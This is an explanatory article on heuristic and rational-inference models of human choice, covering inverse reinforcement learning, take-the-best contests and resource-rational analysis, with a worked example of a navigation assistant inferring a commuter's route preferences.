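# Heuristic and rational-inference models of human reasoning in AI systems that learn from people

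## Two ways to model a person, and why a learning machine needs one

Heuristic models and rational-inference models are two families of theory about how people get from what they want to what they do. Psychologists and economists built them to explain human choice. They matter for AI because some systems learn what people want by watching what they do, and the same action can have different explanations. A person who takes the stairs may like the exercise, or may not know that the building has a lift. Any person or machine that infers wants from actions therefore relies on some assumption about how wants produce actions.

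A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the available information. Examples include "take the road you took yesterday" and take-the-best, which compares two options on the most telling cue that separates them and ignores the rest. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, describe satisficing, a rule Herbert Simon made famous in the 1950s, in which people set a level that would be good enough and take the first option that reaches it. Whether a heuristic serves a person well depends on where they use it. Hahn (2026) therefore holds, in *Human Rationality in Research*, that an account of someone's heuristics is incomplete without an account of the environment those heuristics fit.

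A rational-inference model explains behaviour as near-optimal reasoning from goals and beliefs. This assumption lets an observer infer goals from actions. If people mostly do what serves their goals, then seeing an action raises the probability of the goals that would make it sensible. By Bayes' rule, the new odds between two hypotheses are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the action's probabilities under each.

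Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe the choice between the two families from an engineer's point of view. A useful model of people should be accurate in the setting at hand and carry over to settings that nobody has tested. Expected utility theory, in which people pick whatever has the highest average value by their own lights, gives predictions in any setting once the modeller knows the utilities. But it is false as a description of people, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to document in the 1970s. The heuristics catalogued through that work can be more accurate case by case, but it is hard to know which one people will use in a new setting. One remedy that Ho and Griffiths review, resource-rational analysis, still assumes that people optimise but also accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes.

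### A commuter with two roads

Suppose a navigation assistant watches a commuter who has two ways to get to work. Road A is scenic and takes 20 minutes. Road B is plain and takes 15. The commuter takes Road A, and the assistant must work out whether scenery matters to this person.

Researchers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations (states), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The reward function describes what the person wants by assigning a number to each state or action. A policy describes what the person does in each state, either as a fixed action or as a set of probabilities over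 actions.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Stuart Russell defined the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for it. Any such algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is the assumed link from reward function to policy and contains all of the learner's assumptions about human rationality.

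The simplest link is optimality, which Ng and Russell used. It assumes that the person always takes a best action. On this assumption, a single trip on A shows that the scenery is worth at least the five extra minutes. But the assumption fails easily, because if the commuter takes A on four days and B on one, no fixed preference explains the record unless the two roads are exactly equal in value.

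Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the assumption in 2007. They did not require an infallible expert, only one for whom better actions are more likely. Their model, which the field now knows as Boltzmann rationality after a formula from physics, gives action $a$ in state $s$ the probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

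Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and the sum runs over all available actions. The rationality parameter β (Ramachandran and Amir wrote it α) measures how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 the person chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows the choices approach optimality. Errors in this model are random, and they become exponentially less likely as the expected reward they lose increases.

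Suppose each minute lowers the commuter's utility by 1, the scenery on A is worth either 0 or 10 with equal prior probability, and β is 0.5.

| Value of scenery | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of taking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −15 | 7.6% |
| 10 | −10 | −15 | 92.4% |

One trip on A therefore gives odds of $e^{2.5}$, or about 12 to 1, that scenery matters. Five trips give $e^{12.5}$, or about 268,000 to 1. The four-and-one record, which the optimality assumption could not handle, gives about 1,800 to 1.

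These figures depend heavily on β, which the modeller supplied, and on multiplying across trips. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.5, five trips would give only the 12 to 1 that a single trip gave before. Ramachandran and Amir could multiply because they assumed that the expert is trying to maximise reward and follows a policy that does not change over time, so that each observed action counts as a separate piece of evidence.

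Maximum causal entropy, the last of the standard models, came out of work on driving. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled drivers' route choices from noisy, imperfect navigation data. Its method finds the distribution over routes that matches the observed trips on features such as time and road type, and has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes as little as possible beyond those features. A 2010 revision, maximum causal entropy, counted only the randomness in the driver's own choices, because including the environment's randomness had made the modelled driver too willing to take risks.

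For a single choice between A and B, maximum causal entropy gives the same formula as Boltzmann rationality. The two models differ when one choice leads to another. For example, drivers might reach a fork where the left branch is a single road into town and the right branch leads to a junction with two more roads, with all three routes equally good. The Boltzmann model splits drivers evenly at the fork and again at the junction, so the left route gets half of them and each right route gets a quarter. Maximum causal entropy gives each route a third, because the further choice at the junction adds to the value of turning right.

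Economists had the formula first. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and Rust's 1987 extension to sequences of choices, the field now known as dynamic discrete choice. The derivation assumes that a person always chooses perfectly, but sees part of each option's value that the observer does not. If those hidden parts follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the person's choices will look random to the observer, with exactly the probabilities that maximum causal entropy gives.

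The same mathematics therefore supports two interpretations of the day the commuter takes B. The Boltzmann interpretation is that the commuter made a mistake, while the economists' is that the commuter had a reason that the observer couldn't see, perhaps a dentist's appointment on that side of town. An assistant has grounds to correct the choice only if it was a mistake, but we can't tell which interpretation is right from how well the formula fits the data.

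### What a habit does to the calculation

Suppose that the commuter started driving on A years before B opened and has never thought about the route since. Out of habit, the commuter always takes A, regardless of how much the scenery is worth to them. The trips are then no evidence about the value of scenery, so the odds should still be even after five trips, but the learner puts them at 268,000 to 1. After ten trips it would put them at about 72 billion to 1, so more data of the same kind increases the error.

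This is misspecification, a mismatch between the behavioural model that a learner assumes and the way the person really behaves. It causes harm once the assistant acts on what it has inferred. A learner that values scenery at 10 will recommend any scenic road that adds less than ten minutes to the trip. If the plain route to a new destination takes 30 minutes and the scenic one takes 39, it will recommend the scenic one, and a commuter who cares nothing for the view will lose nine minutes on every such trip. Researchers call this kind of loss regret, the value lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one.

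The obvious fix is to let the learner consider habit as an explanation. If habit has a prior probability of 10%, whether or not the commuter likes scenery, the odds after five trips that the commuter likes scenery are about 7 to 1 instead of 268,000 to 1. After twenty trips, all on A, the odds fall to about 3 to 1, because a Boltzmann commuter who loves the view should still take B about one day in thirteen, so a perfect record is evidence of habit. Adding this one hypothesis is a large improvement, but it works only because somebody thought of habit beforehand, and people depart from Boltzmann rationality in many other ways.

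A false belief would mislead the machine in the same way. If the commuter has never heard that B opened, taking A is sensible and again shows nothing about scenery. Inverse planning, which cognitive scientists developed alongside IRL, allows for this by inferring goals and beliefs together, looking for the combination that would make the observed actions a sensible plan. Rawat and Rust date its standard formulation to a 2009 paper by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum. Inferring both makes the actions harder to interpret, because "likes scenery" and "does not know about B" can each explain the same five trips, and only further observation can distinguish them.

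In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) regard the standard models of human behaviour (optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy) as misspecified, and point to measurable differences between human data and the data these models generate. They doubt that anyone will ever write down a behavioural model that is not misspecified, except perhaps in narrow domains. On that view, the useful question is how much error an inference can tolerate, and answering it requires proofs about what behaviour can reveal.

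### Copying a person, or inferring what the person wants

The rule "takes A" predicts all five trips with certainty, while the Boltzmann model with scenery at 10 gives only a 67% chance that the commuter takes A five times in a row. The rule works better for anyone who only needs to know where the commuter's car will be tomorrow morning.

When road A closes, the rule makes no prediction, and it contains no information about what the commuter wants. The inferred reward function can still make one. If a second scenic road takes 22 minutes and has the same view, the function gives an 82% chance that the commuter will choose it over B. This forecast, which no record of past trips contains, is useful if the commuter really loves scenery, but it may well be wrong if the commuter was driving A out of habit.

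"Takes A" is about the poorest heuristic one could pick. A satisficing commuter who accepts the first road that takes under 25 minutes would also have driven A on all five days. That rule still applies when A is closed, because the commuter can try another road and keep it if it is quick enough. But there is no guarantee that the commuter will still satisfice, with the same threshold, in the new situation. Ho and Griffiths raise this difficulty about heuristics in general, and it is an empirical one.

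Machine learning has the same divide, between imitation learning and IRL. Imitation learning copies a person's policy without inferring what the person wants. But engineers often use IRL as a tool for imitation, and then, as Skalse and Abate note, it hardly matters whether the learned reward function matches the person's real intentions. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, by the expert's own standards, without recovering the expert's reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as minutes driven and miles of scenery, any policy that matches the expert's totals earns the same reward whatever the weights are, so the learner doesn't need to know the weights.

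That is a strong result for copying, but the guarantee compares the learner with the expert only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. It also ties the learner's performance to the expert's. A machine that copies our habitual commuter will waste five minutes on the road every day if the view really is worth nothing to the person it serves.

The reason to go further and infer what people want is that circumstances change. Ramachandran and Amir call the reward function the most succinct, robust and transferable description of a task, because a learner that has it can compute a new policy when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied so little that past data contain almost no record of what buyers do when it is low. A model that only summarises behaviour therefore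 has no basis for predicting what they would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish car owners want, and in 2022 computed how they would behave under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

Those results were computed rather than observed, but Rawat and Rust also cite field experiments in which a model of this type, fitted only to the control group, accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour. They also cite a 2018 simulation of a four-legged robot. After the researchers disabled two of its legs, a version trained by imitation failed completely, while a version that had inferred a transferable reward function learned a new crawling gait. The demonstrations did not come from people, though, so human habits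 and mistaken beliefs could not distort the inference.

Inferring a reward function does not guarantee transfer either. Rawat and Rust describe a self-driving car whose designers infer rewards from city traffic but fail to separate what drivers want from how city traffic behaves. The car may do well in the city and badly on country roads, much as a pure imitator would. They add that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational people, who decide with limited knowledge and computing power. The commuter and most other people a machine might learn from are boundedly rational.

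Choosing between the two kinds of model therefore requires evidence on which one still works in a new setting and how much a wrong model harms the person. A rule that fits yesterday's trips may give no prediction for tomorrow's, but then the assistant at least has a chance to detect that it doesn't know. An inferred reward function always produces an answer, and after five trips on road A it gives that answer odds of 268,000 to 1.

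## Tests of simple rules on real data

By the end of the twentieth century, most psychologists regarded heuristics as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy. A few tested this by comparing simple rules with standard statistical methods on the same real-world questions. The results bear only indirectly on models of people. If a rule that ignores most of the evidence is as accurate as a method that weighs all of it, a sensible person may well use the rule, and an observer who assumes that people weigh everything would be wrong about how that person thinks.

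### Which city is larger?

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) ran what they believed was the first such contest. The task was to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants, using nine yes-or-no cues. A cue discriminates between two cities when one has the feature and the other lacks it. The cue's discrimination rate is the share of all pairs in which this happens, and its validity is how often the city with the feature is the larger one in those pairs.

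| Cue | Validity | Discrimination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the national capital? | 1.00 | 2% |
| Was it once an exposition site? | 0.91 | 25% |
| Does it have a major-league football team? | 0.87 | 30% |
| Is it on the Intercity train line? | 0.78 | 38% |
| Does it have a university? | 0.71 | 51% |
| Was it in East Germany? | 0.51 | 27% |

Take-the-best works through the cues as follows:

1. If you have heard of only one of the two cities, choose that one. If you have heard of neither, guess.
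2. If you know both, look up the most valid cue for each.
3. If one city has the feature and the other doesn't, as far as you know, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. Otherwise go to the next most valid cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

Suppose neither city is the capital or a former exposition site, and only the first has a major-league football team. Take-the-best stops at the football cue and picks the first city, even if the second has an Intercity station, a university and a state government. Tallying, the other simple rule in the contest, counts the features in each city's favour and picks the city with more, so in that case it would choose the second city by three to one. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, estimates a weight for every cue from data, allowing for overlap between cues, and adds up the weighted cues.

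Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the 83 cities and knew from none to all of the facts about them. Each judged all 3,403 pairs. Averaged over every state of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair, while the other two used all 20.

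This tie is weaker evidence for take-the-best than it looks. A variant that tried the cues in random order still scored 64.7%, so knowing which cue is best added only about one percentage point. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also computed the regression weights from the true populations of the same cities they then used to score the method. This favoured regression, but it leaves open how well any of the methods would do on new cities.

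### Twenty data sets, and cases held back

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein took up that question in 1999 with 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, ten of them from a textbook on regression. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, from cues such as writing scores. They estimated each method on half the data and scored it on the other half as well. In the half used for estimation, regression did best. In the unseen half it came last:

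| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 68% |

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall in *Homo Heuristicus* that they asked audiences at the time to guess how accurate take-the-best would be compared with regression. Experienced decision theorists put it 5 to 10 points behind, and nobody guessed that it would be more accurate. It was ahead by only three points, but it is more surprising that a method could ignore about two-thirds of the information without losing accuracy.

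In 2003, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, used the German cities data to compare take-the-best with potentially stronger methods than regression: a neural network, two methods that judge by similarity to stored examples, and a decision-tree algorithm. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when they learned from up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind when they learned from more. But the scoring included the cities that the methods had learned from, which rewards memorising. Henry Brighton rescored the comparison in 2006 on unseen cities only, and take-the-best scored highest at every sample size.

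### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with a standard decomposition from statistics:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

When a method is fitted separately to many samples of the same size from one environment, bias is the gap between the average of the fitted models and the truth. Variance measures how much the fitted models differ from one sample to the next. Noise is whatever no method could predict.

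In one illustration, Gigerenzer and Brighton invented a town whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve, and drew samples of noisy temperatures from 30 days. A quadratic curve is biased here because it can't match a cubic one however much data it gets, whereas a tenth-degree polynomial can match it and has no bias. The quadratic still predicted better, because the tenth-degree curve fitted the noise in each sample and so changed from one sample to the next.

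Take-the-best keeps variance down by ranking each cue on its own validity and ignoring how the cues overlap. One can test this explanation by changing only the ranking. A "greedy" version takes the overlap into account by ranking each cue on its validity among the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. It provably fits known data better than take-the-best, but on unseen German cities its accuracy dropped to about the level of the complex methods.

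However, the greedy version predicted better than take-the-best in an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, even though take-the-best had no bias there. Ignoring the overlap between cues can therefore make predictions worse, but it tends to improve them when data are few and noisy. Researchers in this tradition call the match between a rule and its environment ecological rationality.

The weights of the cues also matter. Suppose a linear model gives four yes-or-no cues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the first cue favours city A, A leads by 8 points, and the other three cues together can give B at most 7. If the first cue is tied, the second is worth 4 and the remaining two at most 3. The linear model therefore always makes the same choice as take-the-best, so there is no need to add up the later cues. With weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two methods can disagree, because the second and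 third cues together can outweigh the first.

Weights like 8, 4, 2 and 1 are called noncompensatory. *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics* (2013) examined 51 natural environments and found that both noncompensatory structures and dominance were common. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every cue. Take-the-best, tallying and any linear model whose weights have the correct signs will then never favour the dominated option. Much of the near-tie in these comparisons may therefore come from pairs on which the methods could not favour different options.

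### Simple rules as very stubborn Bayesians

Gigerenzer and Goldstein took their result as proof that good inference need not follow the classical norms of rationality. Parpart, Jones and Love showed in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018) that tallying and take-the-best are themselves limiting cases of Bayesian inference.

Their derivation of tallying starts from a linear model in which the learner already knows which way each cue points. Before seeing any data, the learner believes that each cue's weight $w_i$ is probably close to zero, with a spread of η around it. Data then pull the weights away from zero. A large η means a weak prior belief, and the result approaches ordinary regression, apart from the fixed directions. As η shrinks, all the weights shrink with it, but for a choice between two options only their relative sizes matter. Dividing by η shows what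 happens to those:

$$\lim_{\eta \to 0} E\!\left[\frac{w_i}{\eta} \,\middle|\, \text{data}\right] = \pm\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

In the limit, every cue's weight has the same size whatever the data, and its sign depends on the cue's direction. A learner with equal weights counts cues, which is tallying. In Bayesian terms, a person who tallies is so sure that the cues matter equally that no amount of evidence will change that belief.

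Take-the-best needs a second model, whose prior suppresses only what the learner knows about overlap between cues. When this prior is infinitely strong, each cue's weight depends only on that cue's validity. A learner who then follows the single strongest cue makes the same choices as take-the-best. But Parpart and colleagues added that decision rule separately, and the same prior produces tallying if the learner instead counts the cues favoring each option. The prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores overlap, but the reliance on a single cue remains an assumption.

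Parpart and colleagues tested a range of priors between regression and the heuristics on the same 20 data sets. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every data set, whether the model learned from 10, 20 or 115 pairs. They conclude that it is better to give information less weight than to discard it. However, they chose the best strength by its accuracy on the test pairs, whereas a real learner would have to choose a strength beforehand.

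Their results also show that the better method depends on the amount of data. In predicting which of two houses sold for more, take-the-best beat regression after 20 training pairs and lost to it after 100. The bias–variance account predicts this, since variance matters less as data accumulate.

Heuristics and rational inference are therefore less opposed than the contests between them suggested. A rational learner with strong and roughly correct beliefs about the environment may use a simple rule. But showing that a heuristic and rational inference produce the same choices reveals little about the mental steps behind those choices. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses heuristics as approximations that need little computation, or does something closer to the intermediate models that heuristics happen to resemble.

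### New cases and new environments

A method can generalise to new cases from the same environment without generalising to a new one. The tests on the 20 data sets measured only generalisation to new cases from the same environment. The two halves of each data set came from the same pool, so a cue that was valid in one half was likely to be valid in the other.

Suppose that take-the-best has two cues. The first decides 60% of pairs with a validity of 0.9, and the second decides the other 40% with a validity of 0.7, so overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 82%. In a setting where the first cue is no better than chance, with a validity of 0.5, accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 58%. Nothing in the procedure reveals the drop unless somebody checks the answers. If the second cue could also decide the first cue's pairs with the same validity of 0.7, moving it to the top would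 raise accuracy to 70%. But that requires new feedback, or someone who understands why the first cue stopped working.

A linear model that had learned in the old setting to give the first cue more weight than the second would do no better here. It would make exactly the same choices and fall to the same 58%, because both methods had learned a pattern that held in only one environment. Some cues are useless in a new setting. One of the nine cues in the German contest was whether the city's abbreviation on car number plates is a single letter, which does not help in comparing cities in France.

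Tests that run forward in time are more demanding, since the world may change between learning and prediction. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe one on seven investment problems, in which 14 optimising methods each used ten years of stock data to choose a portfolio for the next month, then moved forward a month and chose again. The competing heuristic used no data and split the money equally. It ranked first of the 15 on one measure of returns and fifth on another that adjusts for risk, and none of the optimising methods consistently earned more. That is encouraging for simple rules, but take-the-best learns its ranking of cues from past cases, so a shift in markets can make it outdated in a way that equal splitting avoids.

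### Do people use take-the-best?

None of these contests included a human decision-maker. They show that a person who used take-the-best would often judge well, which is a reason to suspect that people use it but not evidence that they do. Newell and Shanks looked for that evidence in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (2003) by tracking what information people paid for.

Volunteers had to pick the more profitable of two fictional companies' shares. They could consult four yes-or-no cues about each company, such as whether its share price had been rising, and the cues differed slightly in validity. After 60 practice rounds with free information, they played 120 rounds in which each cue cost a penny. In most versions of the experiment, a correct choice earned five pence. Someone using take-the-best should buy the most valid cue first and stop as soon as a cue separates the two shares.

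The first experiment varied the stakes. When a correct choice earned five pence, people kept buying information after finding a separating cue in 15% of rounds. When it earned ten, which made information cheaper relative to the reward, they did so in 64%. Arndt Bröder had found the same pattern in 2000 in a similar game, where he classified 65% of people as users of take-the-best when information was expensive and about 15% when it was cheap or free. Both results are roughly what one would expect if people choose strategies partly by their cost.

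The third experiment was designed to favor take-the-best. Newell and Shanks told the 24 participants how the cues ranked and removed chance from the outcomes. Following take-the-best would have earned about £3.50, compared with £1.20 for buying every cue. Sixteen people searched the cues in the right order, and 11 of those also bought surplus information in fewer than a fifth of rounds, a threshold that allows for slips. Newell and Shanks put adherence at "an impressive 75%", but that figure seems to cover only the 16 who searched correctly. Of all 24 participants, 11 met both criteria. One participant bought all four cues in every round and earned 75 pence, while another never bought a surplus cue and earned £3.47 with the same accuracy.

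The samples were small and the game was artificial, but the differences between individuals are hard to explain if the environment alone determines which rule people use. Bröder and Newell (2008) reviewed their own later experiments in *Challenging some common beliefs* and listed time pressure and having to recall the cues from memory among the influences on strategy. They also questioned the common assumption that weighing several cues takes much more mental effort than relying on one.

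These findings depended on knowing what information people bought. By Newell and Shanks's count, take-the-best picks the wrong share in only eight of the 120 pairs. In the other 112, it makes the same choice as a player who weighs all four cues perfectly. An observer who saw people's choices, but not what they looked up before choosing, could have told the two kinds of player apart on only eight pairs.

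## Resource-rational analysis and its laboratory tests

Newell and Shanks's participants bought more surplus information when the prize for a correct choice went up. Take-the-best can't explain this, because it prescribes the same search whatever the prize. An explanation has to weigh the value of information against its cost. Resource-rational analysis does this, and it counts time, memory and attention as well as money. It assumes that people think in whatever way gives the best results after accounting for the resources that thinking uses, and derives from this which heuristic they should use in a given setting.

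### From Simon to a formula

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a sensible way of making decisions must suit both the environment and the limits of the decision-maker's mind. He treated those limits as part of the environment, which he said may lie partly "within the skin of the biological organism". Gigerenzer and others built on his ideas by looking for simple rules that suit particular environments.

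In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson set out rational analysis, a method in which the researcher specifies a goal and an environment, assumes as little as possible about mental limits, derives the best behaviour and compares it with what people do. He and Robert Milson had already modelled memory as a store that ranks items by how likely a person is to need them again, estimated from how often and how recently they came up before. The model correctly predicted how frequency, recency and the spacing of practice affect recall. But a method that assumes hardly any mental limits can't explain the mistakes those limits cause. The exact solution to many everyday problems would also take far more computation than a brain can do.

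AI researchers had met the same difficulty with machines. In 1995 Stuart Russell, who later defined inverse reinforcement learning, and Devika Subramanian developed a standard called bounded optimality, which a program meets if no other program the same machine could run would do better. Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman applied this standard to people in 2015 under the name resource-rational analysis. Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality by it, so that a rational person is one whose ways of thinking make the best use of limited time and brainpower.

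Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the definition as a formula. Slightly simplified, the resource-rational heuristic is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H}\Big(E[u(\text{result}) \mid h] - E[\text{cost} \mid h]\Big)$$

Here $H$ is the set of heuristics the person's brain can carry out, and $u(\text{result})$ is the value of the judgment or decision heuristic $h$ produces. The cost depends on how long $h$ takes, how much mental capacity it uses, and what else the person could have done with that capacity. Both averages depend on the environment and on what the person already knows.

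Solving this equation before every decision would take more thought than it saved. Lieder and Griffiths hold that nobody has to, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already mostly solved it, and a person facing a decision applies the resulting rule. They contrast this with the economist George Stigler's 1961 account, in which shoppers work out for themselves how many shops to visit. Stigler also counted only the cost of collecting prices and left out the effort of comparing the products afterwards, which Lieder and Griffiths include.

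Proponents of resource-rational analysis don't expect people to reach the optimum exactly. Nobody's experience covers the whole environment, so a refined version of the formula selects the heuristic that should do best given only the information a person has inherited or learned. Choosing among heuristics also takes effort, and people may need further heuristics to make that choice.

### The method step by step

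Lieder and Griffiths describe five steps:

1. State the problem that a mental ability solves, and what an ideal solution would be.
2. Assume a set of basic mental operations that could approximate the solution, with a cost for each, and say how much extra accuracy is worth.
3. Find the procedure that strikes the best balance between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with people's answers and response times.
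5. Where they differ, revise the assumptions and repeat, until the predictions are accurate enough or the assumptions are realistic.

The third step is the hard one, and Ho and Griffiths explain how to do it with Markov decision processes, which engineers already use. In the commuter's problem, a state was a place on the road and an action was a turn. In a model of thinking, a state is what the person currently believes, and an action is either another computation, such as recalling last week's traffic, or the decision to stop. Each computation carries a small penalty, and the reward for stopping is the expected value of whichever option then looks best. The optimal policy specifies what to think about next and when to stop, and a computer can find it with the same algorithms that find a route.

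### Deciding from one sample

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, applied this way of reasoning to a puzzle about Bayesian models of the mind. The average of many people's answers often matches the ideal Bayesian answer, even though the individual answers don't. When people are asked to predict the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes, their median answer is close to the ideal. But their answers vary about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had thought of one or two cakes. Michael Mozer and colleagues had objected in 2008 that relying on two samples is quite different from Bayesian inference. Vul and colleagues asked whether taking a couple of samples might still be the best use of a person's time.

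Suppose, for example, that a person must choose between two options and gains 1 for picking the better one. The person imagines possible outcomes, called samples, each of which favours the better option with probability 0.7, and then picks the option that most samples favour. With three samples, the person picks the better option if all three or exactly two favour it, which has probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$.

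| Samples | Probability of choosing the better option | Value after paying 0.03 per sample | Value after paying 0.05 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.634 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.687 | 0.587 |

With a penalty of 0.03 per sample, taking three samples is best, and with a penalty of 0.05, taking one is best. Stopping at two is never best, because the second sample changes nothing if it agrees with the first, and the person has to toss a coin if it disagrees.

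The model now predicts the error rate. A person who loses 0.03 per sample should choose the worse option 22% of the time, and one who loses 0.05 should do so 30% of the time. The model also predicts the effect of changing the stakes. If the better option becomes worth 2 and the person still loses 0.05 per sample, the best number of samples becomes five and the error rate falls to 16%. In the Boltzmann model, by contrast, the modeller has to supply the rationality parameter β, and the model has no rule for how β should vary with the difficulty of thinking.

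In Vul and colleagues' own model, the only drawback of taking more samples is the time it takes, and even the better-supported option can turn out wrong. If the evidence is equally likely to have any strength between a toss-up and certainty, a random guess is right 50% of the time, a choice based on one sample 67%, one based on three samples 70%, and one based on a full calculation 75%. One sample therefore gives two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that a full calculation would.

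The value of further sampling depends on how long each sample takes. Vul and colleagues imagine someone with 100 seconds who needs one second to act and earns a dollar for each right answer. Guessing at random earns $50 on average. If the person takes one sample per decision and each sample takes another second, there is time for only 50 decisions, and all of them must be right to earn the same $50. When wrong answers lose as much as right answers gain, guessing earns nothing on average, and one sample per decision is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling.

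This derivation removes one reason for thinking that people can't be Bayesian, but it doesn't show that they are. It also assumes that a person can already draw samples in the right proportions, which may require most of the computation. Lieder and Griffiths do cite experiments in which people chose the more rewarding of two options more consistently as the payments rose, as the model predicts.

### What people did in the laboratory

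The most convincing test, by Lieder, Paul Krueger and Griffiths in 2017, began with a heuristic that nobody had described before. Participants chose among several bets whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They knew the probability of each colour, but had to click to reveal the payoffs one at a time. The researchers used a computer to derive the resource-rational strategy for different versions of the task.

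When the stakes were low and one colour was much more likely than the rest, the computer found a strategy that combines take-the-best and satisficing. A person using it looks only at what each bet pays if the most likely colour comes up, and takes the first bet whose payoff is good enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy specifically on the kind of problem for which it was optimal. The strategy was calculated before anyone looked for it in people, so it is hard to dismiss as an explanation made up to fit known behaviour.

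People were further from the optimum when they had to plan several moves ahead. In work from 2018 that Lieder and Griffiths review, people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, but matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. The model still correctly predicted that people would plan differently in different environments and would settle for less as they gathered more information.

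The 86% and 55% figures are compatible because different ways of thinking can be almost equally good. In the sampling example, a person who always took five samples at a cost of 0.03 would never follow the optimal strategy, but would still get 99% of its value. The higher figure may be enough for a psychologist studying how well people think, but the lower one matters more for a machine that infers what people want from their behaviour, because that inference depends on what people actually do.

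Other experiments suggest a reason for the gap. In 2006 Xavier Gabaix and colleagues tested a model in which people decide what to examine next by weighing only the immediate improvement against its cost. The model correctly predicted people's suboptimal searches in a simple task and explained choices among many complex options better than earlier models. People may therefore consider the time and effort that thinking takes but plan their thinking only one step ahead.

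People sometimes think too much. In one common experiment, they watch a cloud of moving dots, say whether more are moving left or right, and earn points for correct answers at their own pace. Watching longer makes each answer more reliable but leaves time for fewer answers, so there is a best point at which to stop. Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen compared people with this optimum in 2014 and found that people wait too long. Newell and Shanks's participants made the same kind of error when they paid for cues they didn't need.

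Ho and Griffiths describe a test in which people chose among three snacks while a camera tracked their eyes. In the model, each moment of looking gives a noisy reading of how much the person likes a snack, and people look where another reading would most improve their choice. This explains why they look longer at snacks they like more, since another look at a snack they are unlikely to choose would do little to improve the choice.

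How people come to use the right strategy is less clear. Lieder and Griffiths cite their own 2017 work, which treats choosing a strategy as its own reasoning problem, with benefits and drawbacks to weigh. They also cite a 2016 study by Mehdi Keramati and colleagues, who found that people combine habit and planning according to how much time they have. But Lieder and Griffiths consider it too early to say how resource-rational people are overall.

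### What a learning machine gains, and what it has to estimate

The satisficing commuter accepted any road under 25 minutes, but might use a different threshold elsewhere. Resource-rational analysis can be used to explain where such a threshold comes from. Andrew Caplin and colleagues showed in 2011 that satisficing with an adjustable threshold is the optimal strategy for some problems in which gathering information takes time or effort.

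Suppose that the travel times of the available roads spread evenly between 15 and 35 minutes, and that checking one more road takes effort worth $c$ minutes. The commuter should keep looking as long as the expected saving from another road exceeds $c$. The best threshold $T$ is the point where the two are equal:

$$\frac{(T-15)^2}{40} = c$$

A threshold of 25 minutes implies that the commuter treats the effort of checking a road as equivalent to 2.5 minutes of travel. If a navigation app cuts that to 0.4 minutes, the threshold falls to 19 minutes. A learner that had only recorded the old rule would predict that the commuter will accept a 20-minute road, while the resource-rational model predicts that the commuter will keep looking. Ho and Griffiths want the approach to transfer to new settings in this way while also describing more realistically how people choose.

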